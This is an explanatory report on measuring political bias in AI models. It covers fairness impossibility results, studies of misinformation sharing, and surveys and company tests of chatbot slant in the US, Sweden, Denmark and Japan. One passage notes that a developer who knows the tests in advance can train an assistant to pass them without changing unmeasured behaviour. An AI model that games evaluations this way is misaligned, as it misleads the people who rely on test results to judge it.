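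ProPublica replied that this was true but "not the whole story". A judge wants to know how often a higher-risk rating is right, but a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about his chance of getting one anyway. That chance was much higher for black defendants.

The two sides mainly disagreed about which numbers measure fairness, so better data would not have ended the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters selected cases had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected how often the ratings seemed to be right, but it had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about.

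### Why no two kinds of equality hold together

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, sort the usual measures of fairness into three notions. For a system that either flags a case or leaves it alone, they come to this:

- Equal rates overall: the system flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the system misses the same share of the cases it should flag in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of the others.
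- Equal meaning: a flag is right equally often in both groups, and so is the absence of a flag.

No two of these can hold together when the groups have different base rates, apart from a few degenerate cases. The base rate is how often something is true within a group, such as the share of defendants who reoffend. A little algebra is enough to prove this incompatibility.

Take equal error rates and equal rates overall. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of cases the system rightly flags among those it should, and *f* the share it wrongly flags among the rest. The system then flags this share of the group:

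*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the overall rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). That product is zero only if *t* equals *f*, in which case the system is no better than chance at identifying whom to flag.

Equal rates overall conflict even more directly with equal meaning. A group's base rate depends only on what share of its members the system flags, how often a flag is right, and how often the absence of a flag is right. Two groups with different base rates must therefore differ in at least one of the three.

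The remaining pair, equal error rates and equal meaning, was at issue in the COMPAS dispute. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability. They required that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% really do reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also required that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Because the scores are accurate on average, each group's average score equals its base rate:

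*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Rearranging gives *p* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *y*. Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, this can hold for two different values of *p* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The system then predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone who reoffends and 0% to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

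Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation for yes-or-no decisions. If *v* is the share of flags that are right, then

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

Suppose a court tool caught 65% of reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of the people it rated higher-risk in each group went on to reoffend. If 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, the tool would wrongly flag 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 28% of the white ones. A gap like the one ProPublica found can therefore arise without anybody intending it. This doesn't determine whether the gap is acceptable, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

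### An assistant that flags false claims

Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 claims from each of two sides. Forty percent of side A's claims and 20% of side B's are false. The assistant catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whichever side they come from.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 400 | 200 |
| True claims | 600 | 800 |
| Flags on false claims | 360 | 180 |
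| Flags on true claims | 60 | 80 |
| Share of all claims with a flag | 42% | 26% |
| Share of flags that are right | 86% | 69% |

Although the assistant is equally good at judging each side's claims, both sides can make a true complaint. It flags Side A's claims far more often, but almost a third of its flags on Side B's claims are wrong, compared with one in seven for Side A.

Flagging the same share of each side's claims would remove one complaint but create another. Suppose the developer makes the assistant flag 34% of each side's claims, or 340 per side. Side B has only 200 false claims, so at least 140 of its flagged claims would be true. Side A has 400, so at least 60 of its false claims would go unflagged.

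Alternatively, the developer could make flags on B's claims as reliable as flags on A's. If the assistant still catches 90% of B's false claims, then by Chouldechova's equation it can wrongly flag only 30 of B's 800 true claims, or just under 4%. But it still wrongly flags 10% of A's true claims, so A has the same kind of complaint that ProPublica made on behalf of black defendants. Unless the assistant has become better at judging B's claims, it would also have to require stronger evidence to flag B's claims than to flag A's.

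A more attractive option is to flag only claims that are certainly false. Suppose the assistant catches just half of each side's false claims but never flags a true one. Every flag is right, and the error rates are the same for both sides. This is an exception to Chouldechova's result, which concerns only whether flags are right. An unflagged claim is still more likely to be false if it comes from side A (25%) than from side B (11%). Side A also gets twice as many flags, but it can't point to a wrong one. The drawback is that half the false claims go uncorrected.

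Of the three notions, equal error rates seem the easiest to defend for a fact-checking assistant, because a true claim is then equally likely to be wrongly flagged whoever makes it. People might accept that standard even though it gives both sides something to complain about. Most users see only their own conversations and would never notice how many flags each side gets, but researchers and campaigners can count them and publish the results.

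Small differences in base rates also cause only small problems. Smola and Smola prove a limit on how informative a system can be, measured by *t* − *f*:

*t* − *f* ≤ (gap in overall rates + largest gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

In the example, the gap in overall rates is 0.16, the error rates are equal and the gap in base rates is 0.20. Dividing 0.16 by 0.20 gives 0.80, which equals *t* − *f* (0.90 − 0.10), the measure of how informative the assistant is. So no fact-checker could be this informative and have smaller gaps in total. To halve the gap in overall rates and keep the error rates equal, a developer would have to halve *t* − *f*, for instance by having the assistant check only a random half of the claims. But if 25% of A's claims were false instead of 40%, the original assistant would flag 30% of A's claims and 26% of B's, a difference that few people would notice.

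### Where the theorems do not apply

The theorems apply only when each flag is factually right or wrong, as with fact-checks, corrections and some refusals. For example, an assistant that refuses requests for election disinformation can wrongly refuse an honest request or wrongly grant a dishonest one, and the sides may differ in how often they make dishonest requests.

The fairness impossibility results do not apply to the question of whether abortion should be legal, because there is no agreed outcome to check the answer against, and so no base rates or false positives. The theorems do not prevent an assistant from presenting both cases equally well, or both sides from giving its answer the same approval score. They are relevant to any factual claims in the answer.

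Even when a claim is factual, the sides may disagree about whether it is true. ProPublica's data recorded arrests, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the base rates are biased. The same can happen with political claims. Suppose side A accepts only half of the 400 verdicts that its claims are false, and the assistant flags the disputed claims as often as the other claims judged false. By A's count, the assistant wrongly flags 240 of its 800 true claims, or 30%, and more than half of the flags on A's claims are wrong. The theorems then matter much less than the disagreement over who decides what is false.

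### Do the sides make false claims equally often?

Several studies have found that American conservatives share more misinformation on social media than liberals do. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election, half of whom had used a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers argue that even a neutral policy against misinformation would have led to more suspensions on the right, so the gap is not evidence of bias.

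Reason magazine objected that the result depends on who defines misinformation. The researchers had asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 news sites, and many conservatives distrust fact-checkers. But they had also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each side, and the difference was about as large. Site ratings are still indirect evidence, because an unreliable site can publish a true story. The researchers warn that these users don't represent Americans in general, and that their study does not rule out bias by the platforms.

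Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied posts on X using Community Notes. In this system, users write corrections, and X publishes those that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed about 60% of their notes on posts by Republicans and 40% on posts by Democrats. Among the 19,569 notes that won enough support from both sides, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as for Democrats. The Republican share was highest on health, at 82%.

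This is harder to blame on biased judges. If Democrats had simply been writing more notes against their opponents, the requirement for agreement should have shrunk the imbalance, but the imbalance grew. A random sample also suggested that Democrats posted more, so the imbalance didn't arise because Republicans had more posts to correct. But these figures are only counts of corrected posts. Users choose which posts to write notes on, and most posts never get one, so we can't use the counts to estimate what share of each side's claims is false or to get numbers like the 40% and 20% in the example.

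Assistants have now produced similar results. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected almost 1.7 million requests from X users asking Grok or Perplexity, another AI tool, to check posts. Both assistants rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often, even though Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity. However, the two assistants agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, so many individual verdicts depended on which one a user asked. The paper also reports that users from both parties were more likely to request checks of Republican posts, which would give Republicans more flags even if both parties' posts were equally accurate.

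If the difference is real, an assistant that corrects both parties' errors equally well will correct Republicans more often. That would be consistent with the US government's truth-seeking principle, but many Republicans might see it as a breach of the neutrality principle. The difference may not last, and may not exist on every topic or in every country, although Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in data from 16 countries. Their argument about sanctions would be the same if liberals shared more misinformation.

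### Does training for truth produce a lean?

A model might also acquire a political lean while learning to tell true statements from false ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They trained base models of three sizes on four collections of statements, including scientific and everyday facts, which produced 12 reward models. Each then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. Eleven of the 12 models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

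Political content in the training data does not explain this, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it. They also tested whether the models had picked up superficial patterns, such as false statements containing "not" more often. That seemed a likely explanation for only one of the four collections, the one written by other language models. They left the cause open.

Perhaps the left-leaning statements were true more often. This may partly explain the lean on climate change, where the sides dispute scientific findings. But the models also scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and taxes, and a model can't learn from scientific facts whether the death penalty is just. Some of the lean must therefore come from something other than truth. The statements themselves may have contributed, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have put one side's views better.

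Another likely source is the text that models learn from before any of this training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the political content of training data. They do not recommend giving every position equal space, and they call for research on how political stances relate to factual accuracy. Such research matters for the proposal to discard inaccurate answers before looking for one that both sides approve. If developers used a reward model like those of Fulay and colleagues for the first step, it might also discard some answers because of their politics. Checking each factual claim separately would reduce that risk.

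### How well models predict different parties' texts

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) proposes another standard of fairness, under which a model should predict every party's texts equally well. The paper measures this by perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each next word or word fragment from 20 equally likely options.

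They tested ten models on party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For ten of the languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their programmes, giving 0 points to the worst predicted and 4 to the best. Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on the model, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3. Conservatives averaged at least 2.4, while liberals and parties to the left of the social democrats averaged around 2 or a little less.

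In the European Parliament, the models predicted the large centre-left and centre-right groups best. They did worse on the Greens and the liberals, but predicted one Eurosceptic group on the right almost as well as the two large groups, so the pattern is not a simple preference for the left. They did worst on members outside any group, many of them from the far right.

Equal perplexity is a questionable standard, because a model that has learned from real text should find unusual language harder to predict. Nationalist programmes may be harder to predict because they are rare in the training data or use distinctive vocabulary, and neither would show that the model opposes their content. But the differences can have practical effects. Models tended to translate speeches less well when they came from parties whose texts were harder to predict. An assistant might likewise put such a party's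 case less fluently in a balanced answer, though Lerner and Yvon did not test this.

They found almost the same differences before and after developers trained the models to follow instructions, and concluded that political fairness depends mainly on the initial training. That conclusion is too broad to draw from perplexity, because later training could still change which arguments an assistant gives or whether it takes a side, even if the same parties' texts remain the hardest to predict.

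### Why passing a list of tests is not enough

Smola and Smola's theorem, named after the Pokémon slogan "gotta catch 'em all", states that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system treats two groups fairly. However many criteria a system satisfies, the groups' data may still differ in some way that another criterion would reveal. Unlike the results about COMPAS, the theorem holds even when the base rates are equal.

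Suppose a tester compares the average length of an assistant's answers to two sides. Side A always gets 200 words, while half of side B's answers have 100 words and the other half have 300. The averages are equal, so the assistant passes. A second test, comparing the share of answers under 150 words, would reveal the difference, but the lengths could still differ in other ways that pass both tests.

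Each criterion requires one average to be equal for the two groups, and the shares of the different kinds of case must also add up to 100%, so 10 criteria make 11 conditions. If there are at least 12 kinds of case, their shares in one group can always be changed without breaking any condition. But a short checklist can be complete if there are only a few kinds of case.

Long checklists are still useful. Smola and Smola measured how much of the difference between two groups remained after a system satisfied the best available criteria. By their measure, two criteria reduced the difference to a tenth of its original size in the COMPAS data, while data on Californians' incomes required 30. The criteria were mathematical and chosen to capture as much variation in the data as possible, so a checklist that people wrote by hand might do worse. The remaining difference may also be harmless.

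The theorem applies to tests of political neutrality only by analogy. In the theorem, two groups are fully equal when their data have identical distributions. Nobody wants an assistant's answers to the two sides to be identical in that sense, because an essay for legal abortion should differ from an essay against it. Someone first has to decide which differences would show a lean, and the theorem provides no criterion for deciding.

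The analogy gives some reason for caution about test results, including those US agencies can request from vendors. An assistant might write essays of equal length for both sides and refuse both equally often, yet give one side more vivid examples. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also train the assistant to pass them without changing any behavior they don't measure.

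## How biased do people and tests find today's assistants?

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall of Stanford studied whether people see a political slant in assistants' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers head-to-head and judge their slant, without naming the models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 assessments in total, or 18 per person.

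### What readers notice

According to Harrison, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People perceived the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

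Both parties saw a tilt in the same direction, so the tilt was probably in the answers. If the hostile media effect were the cause, Democrats would have complained of a lean to the right. Participants also didn't know which company had made each model, so they weren't reacting to OpenAI's or Musk's reputation.

Two answers about the death penalty show what participants were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, because human life is always valuable and an execution rules out a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

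When the researchers gave other models the same kind of instruction, people saw less slant, rated the answers higher in quality and said they were more likely to consider using the models. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, although their interest in using the models rose only modestly. The instruction made the answers more likely to contain words such as "complex" and "balance".

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey, covering the major models available by late summer 2025. Every model except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok scored furthest left. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality, above answers that favoured their own party.

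People who like an answer may be less likely to call it slanted, so these ratings alone don't prove that balance made the answers seem better. The experiment with the neutrality instruction is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers. Neither result shows that people would reject a left-leaning answer, since a person can notice an answer's slant and still accept it.

Surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, and companies have since replaced the models tested in both rounds. Most of the newer evidence comes from tests in which a journalist, a researcher or another model judges the text.

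### The *Washington Post*'s test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put questions from the same study to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that a reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

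| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments more often than any other model, but it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often. Arya's result is surprising because Gab says it built the model on conservative principles, and Arya scored far to the right in Brookings' quizzes. The quizzes had models react to fixed statements, while the *Post* let them choose their own arguments.

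The test's main weakness is that the *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words. Anthropic replied that Claude usually has more space to include context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. But 30 words are enough to present two sides. An assistant could write: "Supporters of legal abortion say women should control their own bodies. Opponents say the law should protect a fetus. Americans disagree about which matters more." That takes 25 words, and Gemini usually wrote something similar. The limit therefore tests whether a model stays balanced when space is short, without forcing its answer to be one-sided.

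A replication of the test shows how much the instructions matter. It put the questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 again, first with the *Post*'s instructions, which produced similar results, and then under less restrictive conditions. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
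| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Besides the word limit, the *Post* had asked for ninth-grade language, no first person and no title for "the essay". The word "essay" may have led the models to argue for one side, as essays often do, but the replication was too small to confirm this.

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which the *Post*'s scoring treats as balance. If few people on either side want conquest, both sides may accept an answer that simply opposes it, so it makes sense to exclude such questions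 when measuring acceptability. But only 95 answers per model remain.

The replication has other weaknesses. It used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic to score answers by those companies' older models, with some checking by hand. It also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude without the standing instructions that people's assistants have. And an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Most of GPT-5.5's answers contained a right-leaning argument, but when the answers to the remaining questions were scored for any preference, 73% of GPT-5.5's and 29% of Claude's leaned left.

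Both sets of figures may be accurate for the conditions they cover. People who ask for a very short answer may get something like the *Post*'s results, while people who let the assistant write at length will more often get both sides. Opponents of abortion may still object if the longer answer presents their case but implies that the other side's is better.

### Forcing a choice

The most lopsided results come from tests that forbid neutrality. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes one that the research group Convovo ran on October 21, 2026. Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American election contests, repeating each question three times. It told the models to name one candidate and not to evade the question or merely list both sides. The prompt named the contest but not the candidates, so the models had to search for them.

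| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. When refusals and answers that named other candidates are included, those shares fall to 75% and 66%.

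These choices depend heavily on the set-up. Convovo also gave the models the candidates' names and parties but no access to search. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 contests, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed both things at once, so we can't tell whether the names or the lack of search made Grok refuse so often. But the 92% figure clearly doesn't describe a preference that Grok will express whenever someone insists.

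Ordinary users are unlikely to see such recommendations. Convovo ran its main test through the companies' programming interfaces, but found that the ChatGPT and Grok chat apps refused to answer the same question. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms, and only 2 of the 576 answers contained an outright recommendation.

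The same gap appeared with much older models. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* found that GPT-3.5 refused to give its opinion in 33 of 62 cases when asked directly, but gave opinions much more often when made to pick a multiple-choice option. An influential claim of liberal bias had relied on such options, and on a model that ChatGPT did not use.

Some testers fault an assistant for giving in to a forced choice at all. In a test for Brazil's 2026 election, the company Vetto has a simulated user insist on a choice between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. Vetto checks whether the assistant points out that there are other options and whether it declines to endorse anyone. An assistant could pass this test by refusing to choose, even if it would pick the same party every time it did choose.

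Forced-choice results are therefore poor evidence about whether both sides would accept an assistant's usual answers. They are more relevant to products that other developers build on the same models, and to tasks in which an assistant has to choose, such as which candidate's leaflet to show first. They may also affect trust, since a Republican who reads that GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time might reject ChatGPT even though it has never told her how to vote.

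### Writing about Swedish politics

Most people who use an assistant for politics probably don't ask for its opinion. They may want help with a speech or a letter, where political bias could also show up. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested this before Sweden's election in September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from online voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks. They wrote three versions of every request, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They sent a total of 148,302 requests to six models. Another model sorted the texts into five categories from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals.

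With neutral wording, OpenAI's model gave mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Claude did so on 31, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. This looks like the reverse of the *Post*'s result, in which OpenAI's model was the most one-sided. The studies differed in language, issues and length, and perhaps in the exact version of OpenAI's model. But the contrast is a reason not to rank companies by a single test.

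The wording meant to be neutral sometimes favored one side. One example was a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the writer to support adoption. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly negative texts about any proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues accept that the choice and wording of proposals could have had this effect, and stress that supporting a proposal is different from leaning left or right.

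Comparing the models with one another avoids some of this problem, because all six received the same requests. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), its texts averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the others −0.03. The *Post* had tested the same version of Grok and found more left-only than right-only answers. These findings are compatible, since Grok can lean left on many American questions and still be more conservative than its rivals on certain topics. In the *Post*'s test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights.

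Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Their measure scores a party +1 or −1 if it agrees or disagrees with a proposal, and +2 or −2 if it does so completely. A model that wrote neutrally about everything would score 0 each time, so its distance from a party on each proposal would be 1 or 2. It would be closest to whichever party had the fewest scores of +2 or −2, whether that party was on the left or the right. The small distance from the Social Democrats may therefore partly reflect how strongly the parties expressed themselves.

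When the requests asked for a particular position, the models usually complied. On average, they supported proposals in 83% to 93% of the texts meant to be favourable and opposed them in at least 97% of those meant to be unfavourable. Campaigners on either side could therefore get most of the help they wanted, which may matter more to them than the default answer. But the researchers have not finished checking the automatic sorting against human judgments. They also tested the models without the conversation history that regular users build up, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

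Tests in Denmark point to a more uneven pattern. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a study in which models took a Danish candidate test and came out at or left of the centre. But when the researchers asked models to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the favourites included both the Red–Green Alliance on the left and the Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives or two other parties first. In a country with many parties, an assistant can disadvantage some of them without consistently favouring the left or the right.

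### How companies test their own models

Anthropic's main test uses paired prompts, such as requests for one essay on why abortion should be legal and another on why it should not. Another model then judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether either is a refusal. Anthropic says the automated version covers thousands of prompts.

In November 2025 Anthropic published political even-handedness scores for its own model and its competitors'. Fortune (2025) reports that 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were even-handed, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All these models now have successors. Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025.

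Grok could score high on paired prompts even though readers in the survey a few months earlier had judged it the most left-leaning of the major models, because the two tests measure different things. Paired prompts test whether an assistant gives each side equal help, while the survey tested its default answer. An assistant might write equally good essays for and against legal abortion and still take a side when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. Both qualities probably matter for acceptance, since a campaigner may care more about equal help and a curious voter more about the default answer.

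OpenAI's test examines what happens when users put their own politics into the question. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each. On immigration, the versions range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is being invaded. A grading model checks the response for five kinds of bias:

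- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The overall bias score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the company says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but were less objective on emotionally charged ones, more so when those prompts were liberal than when they were conservative.

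OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This is little evidence of how often political answers are biased, because it covers responses on every subject. If one response in 1,000 concerned a contested political question and a tenth of those were biased, only 0.01% of all responses would be biased. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

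Both companies use models as graders, and graders can disagree. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval* reports that, with the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. These rates are less impressive when most pairs pass, because two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

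The disagreements also follow a pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the graders on a sample of 250 prompts and finds that their scores differ most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one response was polite but empty, for instance only noting that the issue was complex. In others, both responses were helpful but one had better evidence or a clearer argument. An opponent of abortion who received the empty response would presumably agree with Claude's grade.

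In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies grading themselves at all. A model may miss biases it shares, the public has little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product, and models' judgments of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model grading answers this way could label a balanced answer left-leaning and miss a far-right one.

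Anthropic admits that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Company tests are still useful for finding specific faults, such as unequal refusals, and are easy to repeat for every model. But a score of 94% for even-handedness doesn't mean 94% of people on each side would accept the answers.

### Where a lean comes from

Shared training text is the most obvious possible cause, because models from rival companies tend to lean the same way. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 proposals, although their developers are on three continents. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the *Post* that training data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Developers may also train on the output of other companies'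 models, which would pass on any political lean. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for Grok's left-leaning answers.

A related explanation is that the models are moderate by international standards and look left-wing only in the United States. For example, opposition to the death penalty is ordinary in Europe, but a majority of Americans have supported capital punishment for decades. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, while in Sweden the models ended up near the middle. That difference fits the explanation, but the Danish results fit it less well because some models there were left of centre by local standards.

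Later training could add to the lean. One comparison of models before and after this training found that it generally made them more liberal. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on true and false statements and found that the models leaned left, though truth alone could not account for the lean. Another suggestion is that training against bigotry makes models wary of ordinary conservative positions, because bigotry and those positions often appear together in online text. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to test without the companies' data.

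Companies can also give an assistant a political lean on purpose. Grok's answers on transgender rights matched Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that somebody at xAI intervened on that topic. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, notes that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. Grok gives left-leaning answers on many American topics and conservative ones on a few, as one might expect if a company trained a model on much the same text as its competitors and then changed particular positions.

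The lean can be changed, whatever first produced it. A single instruction made the models in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study seem more neutral, and Gemini gave both sides even in 30 words. Hall told the *Post* he was surprised that other companies had not caught up. The causes matter more for forced choices, where the model has to pick one side and an instruction to present both doesn't help.

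A lean can also come from outside the model. During Japan's election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various fictitious voters should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could reach, according to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026). If one party's material is easier to find, even a model that treats all sources alike may favour that party. OpenAI's bias test left out web search, so it could not have detected this kind of lean.

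## Do political opponents approve the same answers?

Stray and colleagues tested their rule, maximum equal approval, by asking 7,434 Americans to judge answers on 20 political issues. They published the results and their dataset, PARETO, in May 2026. The results are encouraging, but participants judged short, anonymous texts with little at stake. They might not approve of the same answers if a company's name were attached, or if the answers concerned a conflict they felt strongly about.

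### How the study worked

The researchers chose issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they wrote a question that splits people into two sides, with wording close to that of established polls. On abortion, one side said it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other said it should be illegal in all or most cases. These sides did not match political camps exactly. Each participant gave a position on four issues, and most took the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others.

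The prompts came from the online forum Reddit, so that they would resemble questions people might ask. There were ten for each issue, or 200 in total, ranging from neutral to heavily slanted. One user asked, "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Another complained that a Spanish-speaking neighbour had slammed a door in their face, and asked whether immigration officers could arrest him.

The researchers collected eight answers to each prompt, or 1,600 in total, with a target length of about 150 words. Five were default answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote two answers, one arguing for each side, then condensed them into a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. The paragraphs for each side had to be the same length,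 and each side went first half the time.

Participants read one randomly chosen answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their approval on the survey's scale from 0 to 1, where "disagree" counts as 0.25, "neither" as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. Fewer than 20 people read each text on average, so the results are more reliable for kinds of answer than for individual texts.

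### What each side approved

The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. On each issue, the researchers labelled one side more conservative and the other more liberal.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
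| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

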